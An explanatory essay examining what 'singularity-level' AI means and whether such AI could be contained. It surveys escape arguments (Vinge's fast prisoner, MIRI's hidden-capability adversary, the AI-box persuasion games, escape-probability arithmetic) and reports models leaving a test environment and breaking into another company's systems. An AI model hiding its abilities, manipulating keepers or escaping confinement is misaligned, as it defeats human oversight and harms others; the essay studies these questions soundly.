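# Can a "singularity-level" AI be contained, and what would the term mean?

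## What "singularity-level" and "contained" can mean

"Singularity-level" AI is an informal term, with no standard definition, for AI so capable that it would start or result from runaway growth in machine intelligence. The singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and drives change faster than people can foresee or steer. It has no agreed measurable threshold either, as Sanders (2026) wrote in the Newsweek article *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Containing an AI means limiting what it can affect by restricting its access to the world, whatever its goals are.

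Serious answers to whether a singularity-level system could be contained range from a flat no to the claim that no such level exists, so there is nothing to contain. People disagree partly about the machines themselves and partly because they use "singularity-level" and "contained" in different senses. The choice of sense can settle the question, since under one common definition the answer is no whatever the machine is like.

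### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, so equations that work around it give no answer there. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people know them. This is Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase, so nobody can tell how much of the wording was von Neumann's, and it does not refer to thinking machines.

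In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

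People who quote the passage often leave out the condition, though it is the part that bears on containment. The condition is odd because the designers would have to ask the machine how to control it, and so would depend on it to give a helpful answer. Good was not pessimistic about this. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. When he estimated the value of one, he arrived at a colossal sum, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

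Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence in a 1983 magazine article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas he thought von Neumann had still meant ordinary progress. In his view, progress without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also wrote that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded" and that the change would be a runaway "beyond any hope of control", two ideas that Good had kept out of his definition. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a superhuman computer, computer networks, closer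 links between people and computers, and biology.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil moved the word back towards Ulam's sense. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it permanently transforms human life. He put the date at 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later sorted these ideas into three schools, described in *Singularity*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong: Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's event horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, and Good's intelligence explosion.

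Two philosophers, meanwhile, tried to fix levels. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. His later and better-known wording is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, built a ladder. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (He quotes Good's famous passage on the way, and his quotation ends just before the words about docility.)

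Chalmers also pulled apart senses of "singularity" that earlier writers had run together. Loosely, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Very strictly, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity, and for the speed half he took an illustration from an early essay of Yudkowsky's. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of researchers' work, and suppose the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The programs now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is

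$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

with infinitely many doublings inside it. Known physics rules that out, as Chalmers pointed out, but speed and intelligence might still climb to whatever the physical limits are, and he thought it unlikely that human brains sit anywhere near them. The sense he adopted himself is a moderate one: Good's explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

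### Five readings, and how anyone would know

Add "-level" to a word with this history and the result could denote at least five different things.

The plainest meaning of "singularity-level" is a machine better than any human at nearly everything, which is roughly what Good defined and what Chalmers called AI+. To show that a machine had reached this level, one would compare it with the best person in each field, on work that takes months as well as work that takes minutes, and find that it did better in almost every field. Beating the average person would show little. These comparisons are easy to score in programming and mathematics, but not in general wisdom and social skills, which are on Bostrom's list. Someone who doubts that abilities can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence will also doubt that the results can be combined into a level.

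The comparison here is with individuals. Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain at many tasks. For example, he noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The distinction matters for containment because the machine will be contained by an institution with staff, tools and other computers. A machine that outperforms every individual may or may not outperform such an institution.

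Good's explosion requires something more specific, a machine that can improve its successors without human help. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. To observe it, people would have to step back from the research altogether, and each of the next two systems would still have to be more capable than the one before it on a measure chosen beforehand. AI that writes most of a laboratory's code while people decide what to try does not qualify, and neither does one unaided improvement followed by a stall. Measured acceleration of AI research is evidence about how near this threshold is, but a laboratory could speed up a great deal without crossing it.

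Self-improvement and all-round superiority to humans are separate thresholds, and an AI could reach either without the other. Chalmers noted that recursive self-improvement need not start at human level, because a system well below that level overall might still be good at designing better systems. A machine could also outperform every human but gain very little from redesigning itself. He imagined a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, those gains level off at about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

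Chalmers's mouse comparison sets a far higher bar, which is hard to test because the testers would be far less intelligent than the system. Exams written by humans stop being informative once a system gets everything right. People can still check answers that they could not have found, such as a proof that a computer verifies line by line, or a drug that works in trials although nobody can follow how the system arrived at it. A steady run of such results across many unrelated fields, each out of reach of large human teams with plenty of time, would be fair evidence of AI++.

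The clause about plenty of time excludes minds that are only faster than ours. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is a difference in kind. He asked his readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. Chalmers draws the same distinction by stipulating that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence. So a machine that did a century of competent human research in a week would change the world but would still not be AI++. The mouse comparison is also imprecise, because "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure of intelligence. Chalmers in effect concedes this when he observes that changing the measure, say to a logarithmic one, can make his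 argument for an intelligence explosion fail.

Vinge's wall across the future differs in that it depends partly on the observers. On this reading, a singularity-level AI is one whose behaviour humans cannot predict. The reasoning, as LessWrong summarises it, is that one must be at least as smart as an agent to predict it. To test this, well-informed forecasters could write down what each new system will do before it starts work, and their predictions could be scored afterwards. A system would meet the definition if they did no better than people guessing blind.

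Prediction would probably not fail on every question at once, though. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's next move but can predict fairly safely that the champion will win. One contributor to the online debate collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argued that even if such minds were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, people might still predict some of their behaviour correctly. Containment may require answers to only a few questions, and some of those are more about the enclosure than the AI inside it.

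In the last reading, "singularity-level" can describe the pace of change rather than a machine, as it did for Ulam and Kurzweil. The evidence is then how much each researcher discovers, how long an idea takes to become a product, and how fast economies grow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) that research productivity has fallen in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. A large and lasting reversal of that decline would be one sign to look for. Many systems of middling ability could together cause it, and it might be hard to count them. Good (1962) remarked that if a group of machines communicated tightly enough, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

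If "singularity-level" refers to a pace of change, containing it would mean slowing it down rather than confining a machine. Whether people can do that is a question about laws, treaties and company policy, which the literature on confining machines barely addresses.

### A definition that answers the question by itself

Several accounts also include loss of control in the meaning of "singularity". Sanders, writing for general readers, describes a hypothetical turning point at which AI "transcends human control and comprehension". Such phrases go back to Vinge's essay, which describes a runaway beyond any hope of control, although there it reads more like a forecast than a definition.

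If "singularity-level" means, among other things, "beyond human control", then nobody can contain a singularity-level AI, because containment is a form of control. This claim is true by definition, so neither successful containment nor an escape could be evidence for or against it. Suppose engineers built a machine as far above people as people are above mice, and held it securely for fifty years while it cured diseases. Under this definition, they would have shown only that their machine was not singularity-level.

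The question is now whether anyone will build something that meets the definition. Answering it requires asking how rising capability affects people's ability to keep control, which was the original question.

Good's definition avoids this problem because it mentions only intellectual activities. He adds control afterwards, as a condition that might or might not hold, so the condition is informative. Bostrom's and Chalmers's definitions also keep capability separate from control, which makes it meaningful to ask how the two are related.

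Defining the term by unpredictability has a milder form of the same defect. If people could predict nothing about a system, they could not predict whether it would stay inside its enclosure or get out. That ignorance is a reason for caution, but it does not justify saying that the system cannot be contained, which is itself a confident prediction.

This leaves three senses of "singularity-level" in which containment is a question about a machine and is still open: a machine better than any human at nearly everything, one that improves its successors unaided, and one far beyond human ability. Anyone who says containment is impossible or feasible should say which of the three they mean, because an argument about a machine as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice may not apply to one slightly better than the best humans.

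### What Altman and Clark claimed in 2026

In 2026, people began using "singularity" to describe the present rather than to forecast the future. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word in two different tenses within five months.

In July Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and called it the moment he and others used to talk about at the lunch table without being serious. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presented this as a claim that AI had reached the threshold where it can improve itself. This self-improvement reading is the reporter's interpretation, since the remarks ABC quotes don't mention self-improvement or name any test. Altman was describing a time that people are living through, so the reading about pace fits his remarks most closely.

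The interview came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into another company's systems. In the quoted remarks, Altman did not offer that as evidence of a singularity. A failure of containment does not show that a system is singularity-level in any sense that concerns ability, because a system can get out of a weak enclosure without being better than people at nearly everything.

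On December 6 a second podcast came out, from the investment firm a16z, in which Altman said people were "on the eve of the singularity". According to Sanders, he talked about models becoming "much smarter than people", found it hard to intuit what they would be able to do, and wanted to limit how far they surpass people so that people can still make good predictions. He also described full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody has yet pushed, and he was not very confident that pushing it would go well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reported the interview as a call for AI companies to agree on common limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Three of the five readings therefore appear in this one conversation, all as descriptions of the future.

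In APPSO's Chinese transcript of the same interview, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), Altman acknowledges that current models can already make new discoveries. He expects people to use the next generation, with a great deal of computing power and some kind of data feedback loop, to invent things that nobody could have invented before. A few minutes earlier, one of his hosts had talked of the singularity as having already arrived, and Altman did not dispute this.

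The July and December statements need not conflict. He could have said "in" because he believes the pace of change is already extraordinary, and "on the eve" because he believes no machine yet improves its successors unaided or far exceeds human ability. This reading is charitable, and he may simply use the word loosely, as most people do. But treating the December statement as a retreat from the July one assumes that he meant the same thing both times, and his own words give little reason to think so.

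Clark's claim is easier to classify because he defined his term. In a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17, he said "The singularity is here", meaning that AI is speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. This is the pace reading, and his evidence fits it. He cited Anthropic's researchers producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, AI work on long-standing mathematical problems and the design of viruses and drugs, and systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. In his introduction to the published text, he wrote slightly more cautiously that the world is in the early stages of the singularity.

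He also quoted Vinge in support, but that quotation fits less closely. Vinge's sentence begins with the condition that greater-than-human intelligence drives the progress, and for Vinge that condition was the whole point. Clark's examples show fast progress with AI doing a growing share of the work. One is that AI systems now outdo the vast majority of software engineers, which is a strong claim about one profession but weaker than saying they outdo the best people in practically every field. On self-improvement, he said that AI "is contributing to its own development", which could be true even if people are still indispensable.

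The day before the lecture, Clark told a panel that his children's toys face more regulation than "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). Under Bostrom's definition, that would be a far stronger claim than any he made in the lecture, and the evidence he gave there would not support it. The remark was a quip about regulation and should probably be read as one. Still, it shows that "superintelligence" is drifting in meaning the same way as "singularity", even though it has a definition and "singularity" never had an agreed one.

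Neither man announced a machine that had crossed any of the three thresholds that give the containment question its meaning. Even if their claims about pace are right, it remains open whether people could contain an AI+ or an AI++.

### What it means to contain an AI

The phrase "whatever its goals are" is important in the definition of containment because containment is supposed to hold even if the system's goals include escaping or doing something terrible. Alignment is the other approach, which gives an AI goals and dispositions that lead it to do what people want without being confined. Alignment has worked if the outcome would still be fine with the barriers removed, and containment has worked if the outcome would be fine with the barriers in place even if the system's goals were as bad as they could be.

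Good described early versions of both alignment and containment, years before either had a settled name. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is alignment. Three years later he wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", with the United Nations in charge of it. Here he was proposing who should control the machine, and he assumed that somebody could. Under the 1965 condition, containment depends on alignment, because if people have to learn from the machine how to control it, the machine must already be well disposed before the controls exist.

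Later writers mostly treat the approaches as rivals. *Why We Need Friendly AI* argues for building humane values into an AI and considers the objection that dangerous systems could simply be confined, for instance without internet access. It replies that confinement sounds promising but runs into many complications. Vinge, who judged confinement "intrinsically impractical", used the word for both physical isolation and rules built into the machine's mind. Only physical isolation counts as containment in the sense used here. Built-in rules are meant to shape what the system is disposed to do, so they belong with alignment, and an argument against one method does not automatically count against the other.

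Containment comes in degrees. The strictest kind is leakproof, which means people can put information into the system but none comes out, not even a sign of whether it has finished its work. Such a system could not do harm through what it communicates, but it would also be useless because nobody would learn what it had found.

One step down is restricted output, where the system may send something out, but only through a narrow channel and in a form its keepers have chosen, such as a yes or no, or a proof that another program checks. According to Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler had this arrangement in mind, with the superhuman device held inside rules or walls so that people could examine its results and use them safely. If the only output is $n$ yes-or-no answers, there are $2^n$ possible sequences of answers, so the system can steer its keepers among at most $2^n$ courses of action. That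 is two for one answer and about a million for twenty. This limits how many outcomes the system can choose between, but not how bad the worst of them is. A single "yes" can be ruinous if the question was whether to release the system, so the choice of questions matters as much as the width of the channel.

Delay, the weakest degree of containment, means only that the barrier will hold for a while. The value of the delay depends on what people do with the time. They might finish the job they built the system for and switch it off, or study it until they have grounds to trust it. A delay is also longer for a system that thinks faster than its keepers. In Vinge's thought experiment, the confined mind runs a million times faster than its keepers, so a barrier that holds for a month of their time has to withstand about eighty thousand years of its thought.

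Containment comes in degrees, so asking only whether people can contain the system is too blunt. Almost any system can be contained by switching off the computer and burying it in concrete, but then it is useless. A reasonable test of meaningful containment is whether the system stays useful while the harm it can do stays bounded.

Let $H$ be the greatest harm the system could do under its restrictions if its goals were as bad as possible, and let $U$ be the benefit people get from it under the same restrictions. $H$ measures the worst case rather than the average or expected harm because containment, by definition, relies on no assumption about the system's goals. The test requires $H$ to stay below a limit fixed in advance for as long as the system runs. The natural comparison for $U$ is a weaker AI that needs no containment, since there is no reason to build the contained system if it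 is no more useful. Meaningful containment, if it is possible, lies between a machine that is switched off, for which $H$ and $U$ are both zero, and an unrestricted one, for which $U$ may be high but $H$ has no limit.

Setting the limit on $H$ is a value judgment. Some people would accept a risk of serious financial damage in exchange for a cure for cancer and others would not, and technical facts cannot settle that disagreement. But the test requires them to set the limit in advance, because otherwise any survivable escape would count in hindsight as successful containment.

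Leakproof containment protects well against harm but fails to keep the AI useful. Delay can meet both requirements for a fixed period if the work gets done in that time. Only restricted output might meet both indefinitely, so the serious arguments about containment are mostly about whether a channel can be wide enough to be useful and narrow enough to be safe. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it plainly weaker than unfettered ones, and that human competition would then favour the unfettered ones. Containment could create the same commercial disadvantage, so that nobody with a rival uses it even if it is possible.

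Self-improving systems make the test harder, largely regardless of how clever they are, because the most valuable thing such a system could send out through its channel is a design for its successor. If people build the successor outside the enclosure, the limit on the first machine's harm does not cover the second. The operators can either contain each new machine too, under restrictions designed for something more capable than its predecessor, or refuse all designs and give up the ability that made the system singularity-level.

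## The argument that a far more intelligent system would get out

Restricted output leaves a channel open, and the best-known argument against containment is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way out through it. Vinge made this argument in response to Drexler's proposal, in the 1993 essay that popularised the singularity. He also thought that Good had described the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequence, which was that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

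### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

At that ratio, one of the masters' days gives the prisoner a million days of thinking time:

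$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ days}}{365.25 \text{ days per year}} \approx 2{,}740 \text{ years}.$$

The prisoner can plan for ten years in just over five minutes of outside time. If the masters read 250 words a minute, the prisoner has nearly three days to choose each word.

This prisoner thinks faster than the masters but no better, so readers can judge the case by imagining themselves in it. Vinge didn't think it was the most important case. He expected a mind that was only faster to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would still be tens of thousands of years by its own clock. A mind that also thought better would presumably need less time to escape.

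The thought experiment appeals to an intuition that depends on two details. The masters want the prisoner's advice and act on it, since otherwise the advice could not free anyone. They also let the prisoner keep thinking between messages. But people who run a program can pause it, so they partly control how much thinking time it gets relative to their own, though pausing would make the system less useful.

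The prisoner also has plenty of time but little evidence. If a master takes one minute to reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for a few sentences, and it can learn new things about the masters only through that link. So the argument seems to need the further claim that a good enough mind can make up for scarce evidence by thinking harder about it.

### Humanity as the prisoner

Yudkowsky defended that claim in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), which puts humanity in the position of the confined AI. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars across the sky begin to change in brightness, one every second. The changes spell out a grid of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. Another grid follows ten years later, and then more. From the first few, physicists work out the laws of a universe with five spatial dimensions. People eventually conclude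 that their world is a simulation running in that universe and that the senders are not very bright. They hide how much they have understood and get out without the senders ever suspecting anything. The whole episode lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity.

That is a ratio of about sixty billion to one, or about sixty thousand times Vinge's. At Vinge's ratio, three days would have given humanity about 8,200 years. The prisoner is also an entire civilisation, so the story assumes a much larger gap than the house example does.

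Yudkowsky's main point is that human scientists learn far less from scarce data than is theoretically possible. One yes-or-no observation can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking out one hypothesis from a billion equally likely ones therefore takes at least thirty such observations, because $2^{30}$ is just over a billion. The first grid alone has more than four million bits, although it is so repetitive that it carries far less information than four million independent bits would. People who plan to contain an AI by restricting its information may be wrongly assuming that it could learn no more from that information than human scientists could.

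The arithmetic is right, but it helps only when the observations are relevant to the question. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and a film of a falling rock may contain very little information about the person holding the camera. He also claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disputes this.

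The story helps readers imagine how a contained system could outwit the people containing it. Readers who find it obvious that humanity would outwit the senders have less reason to feel safe when they are in the senders' position. But the story isn't evidence that real enclosures can be escaped, because its author chose to give this one a way out.

### The case without the fiction

*The Problem*, a statement of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses a smaller ratio. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and so do about two centuries of work a week. MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time. It still expects them to win a conflict, for the same reason a modern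 army would beat a medieval one. It also expects such an adversary to hide its abilities and prepare many plans at once: "Only one of them needs to work".

MIRI writes very little about containment barriers. It grants that strict enough containment would work, such as burying a superintelligence deep underground with no network or human contact, but objects that the system would then be useless. MIRI argues that companies build AI to change the world, so they give it the access it needs to do that. The argument is partly about commercial motives, and it concludes that people will not contain a superintelligence in any way that leaves it useful.

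In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to prove something stronger. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible", and wants the kind backed by a mathematical proof from stated axioms, not the kind that means only that the speaker can see no way to do the thing. His survey collects impossibility results from fields as far apart as control theory and economics, but it covers control in a broad sense that includes alignment, and containment gets about a page. There he reports a consensus among researchers that nobody can maintain confinement, and cites a formal proof about what computer programs can decide. He also quotes Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", which leaves open that such a system may be possible but pointless.

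The rest of Yampolskiy's case is informal. He sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. Babies get much more capable adults to look after them, but they don't control those adults. He also thinks a machine guard wouldn't help, because it would have to be at least as intelligent as the prisoner, and then somebody would have to control the guard. This regress follows only if a barrier has to be as intelligent as what it holds. Walls have no intelligence and still hold people, and the dispute is over whether anything similar could hold a superintelligence.

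### The argument in steps

These writers differ in emphasis, but their arguments share a common core:

1. The system is far more capable than its keepers, even counting their tools.
2. At least one channel connects it to the outside world.
3. It has a motive to leave.
4. Its keepers cannot foresee every route by which it might leave.

Therefore it will get out.

The four premises do not establish the conclusion, because the keepers' inability to foresee every route does not mean that one is open. In noughts and crosses, a careful player never loses, however brilliant the opponent, because no strategy beats correct play. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that at least one route is open and the system can find and use it in the time it has. A defender of containment could accept the other four premises and deny this one.

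Vinge and Yudkowsky assume the capability gap. MIRI argues for it, pointing out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. These are good reasons to expect machines to surpass individual people. But the premise compares the AI with an institution that has computers, perhaps including slightly weaker AIs, and the size of that gap depends on how suddenly the strongest system arrives. A reader commenting on *The Problem* on LessWrong objected that its overall case leans on a very fast takeoff, or rise in AI capability. If people had several years with near-human systems first, they could use them to build better defences.

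The second premise has the best support, since containment that lets nothing out is useless, but it is weaker than it looks. Vinge's prisoner gives free-form advice, which can carry a lot of information. A reader could find that example convincing and still doubt that the same prisoner could escape by answering yes or no to twenty questions chosen by its keepers.

Showing that such a system would have a motive to get out takes more argument, because machines don't automatically have human desires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, says it is confused to think that an AI might "break free" of its source code or spontaneously develop human-like desires. MIRI argues instead that the motive would come from ordinary goals. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources,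 so people who might interfere become obstacles. For example, if the goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall would be.

MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish to show that a system can pursue a goal relentlessly without human feelings, since it changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them. But the example also counts against the argument that a far more intelligent system would get out, because Stockfish is superhuman at chess and has never tried to act outside the game. Its goal and its options lie entirely within the game. MIRI can reply that people want AI for long tasks in the real world, where the goals and options would extend beyond any enclosure. That seems right for an AI that runs a large engineering project, but less obvious for one that answers separate questions and has no lasting aim.

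This offers little reassurance, though, because a barrier that works only while the system doesn't want to leave is not containment. The third premise matters for predicting whether the system will escape, but it is irrelevant to judging the barrier.

One argument for the fourth premise concerns Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it does by making the predicted moves. Yampolskiy turns this into a proof by contradiction, in which a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as intelligent as a system that is by definition more intelligent than any person. At most, this shows that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions,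 and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still predict them better than chance.

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) limits the point in a similar way. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much the keepers know about the setting. A companion article, *Rich domain*, calls a setting rich if it has too many possibilities for people to search for all the best strategies and its known rules do not easily yield absolute limits on what anyone could achieve. Its scale runs from noughts and crosses, treated as pure logic, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

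This is probably the best support for the missing fifth premise. A real computer sits in a building with staff, which puts it near the rich end, where people have often been wrong about what was possible. Still, being unable to rule out an escape route doesn't show that one exists. Much depends on whether engineers can build an enclosure simple enough to resemble noughts and crosses.

### The AI-box experiments

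Any useful enclosure lets the AI communicate with people, and it may be able to persuade them to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to test this on people who said that nothing an AI could say would make them release it. He played the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, and the other person played a gatekeeper with sole power to let it out. Gatekeepers could make any resolution in advance and answer "no" to everything, but they had to keep talking. If Yudkowsky failed, he would pay them.

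He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, won the first and lost the next two, then stopped with three releases in five games.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, not be tricked into it. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that sceptics could not read what had happened and decide that they would have held out. He has never published the transcripts.

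If the players reported the results honestly, one loss is enough to refute the very strong claim that no words from anyone could change a determined gatekeeper's mind. The games show little else. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, their three losses would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate of loss. But Yudkowsky chose the early ones because they believed in boxing, and by his account the later ones were mostly curious.

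It is also unclear whether the games understate or overstate the danger. A human player is a poor stand-in for a superintelligence, so the real danger may be greater. But a real gatekeeper would have far more than $10 at stake and could walk away or ask a colleague, and a sensible laboratory would not let one person open the box. The rules also let the AI player decide the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI. Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether the tactics that worked on the gatekeepers would also work on a real guard. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another loss, but gatekeepers who hold out for the full two hours have less reason to publish their accounts. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

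### How certain is the conclusion?

Defenders of the argument often say that the keepers must be right every time, while the system needs to succeed only once. Suppose that each route has a chance $q$ of working and that the system can try $k$ independent routes. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If $q$ is 1%, a hundred routes give a 63% chance of escape and five hundred give more than 99%.

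This assumes that failure costs the system nothing. Suppose instead that the keepers notice half of all failed attempts and shut the system down for good when they do. With the same 1% chance per attempt and no limit on the number of attempts, the chance that it ever gets out is only about 2%:

$$\frac{q}{1-(1-q)(1-d)} = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.5} \approx 0.02,$$

where $d$ is the chance that the keepers notice a failure. The system now has to be lucky or invisible every time. MIRI's answer is that a superintelligence would lie low until it could win outright. That is plausible, but a system that waits for one good opportunity gives up the advantage of many attempts. Its chances then depend on $q$, which could be far above 1% if the capability gap is as large as MIRI expects. No formula can supply that number.

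Yampolskiy says that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." This rules out containment only if the AI is meant to run forever. A barrier with a constant 1% risk of failure each year has an even chance of failing within 69 years, but if its keepers switch the AI off after five years, the total risk is about 5%.

None of this makes escape certain, and most people who make the argument do not say it is. Vinge wrote of "little doubt". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upwards of 90% if governments do not respond aggressively, but that forecast is about the whole situation, not containment specifically. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that by calling alignment lethally difficult he does not mean that people will fall short of some ideal of provable safety. Yampolskiy does claim proof, but he mainly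 tries to prove that nobody can guarantee complete safety, which is a much weaker claim than that containment is certain to fail. He connects the two claims by arguing that partial safety is no safety at all where extinction is possible, which is a value judgment, as is any limit on acceptable harm.

Critics of this argument often complain that nothing could count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about the wider case for AI catastrophe, and especially about a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, which they say lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have an interest in the answer, because they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but the complaint also has force against the argument about containment. Whatever barrier an engineer describes, someone who doubts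 containment can say that the system would think of a way past it. If the barrier holds for ten years, the doubter can say, as Yampolskiy does, to wait longer.

The usual reply is that in security, a designer's failure to think of a way to break a lock is weak evidence that the lock is secure, because the designer may have missed one. It therefore makes sense to put the burden of proof on the person who wants to keep something dangerous behind it. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not justify a figure like 90%, because being unable to rule out an escape is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

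The argument could still yield predictions if its proponents specified the size of the intelligence gap, the width of the channel and how long the barrier has to hold. For example, it implies that escapes from behind a fixed barrier should become more common as the system's lead over its keepers grows. People could test that with weaker systems and weaker keepers, although the escapes from test environments in 2026 are a poor test because nobody had measured the gap. However, MIRI points out that a system with no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different position from one that has such a chance, and nobody can safely test the second kind to find out whether results from the first carry over.

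## The computability proof that containment is impossible, and its reach

Part of Yampolskiy's case is a formal proof that does not depend on the size of the capability gap. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can compute. They published a revised version under the same title in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021. The Max Planck Society publicized it in a press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, whose title is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

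The theorem is correct, but it concerns whether anyone can always predict what a program will do, not whether anyone can keep it confined.

### The halting problem

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another's text as input. The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program T and any input I and always determines, in finite time, whether T, given I, would eventually stop or run forever. Running T is not enough, because if it is still going after a billion steps, it may stop at the next one or never.

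Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such tool can exist. Suppose one did. Then a programmer could use it to write a program G that takes a program's text, uses the tool to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. If the tool's answer is "halts", G runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", G stops. Now give G its own text. Whichever answer the tool returns about G, G does the other thing, so the tool is wrong about at least one program. (Turing's own version, as Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out, asked whether a machine would ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent.)

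Computer scientists call a question undecidable when no single program can give the right answer in every case. Many individual cases may still be easy, such as whether a program that only prints one word will halt.

### From halting to harm

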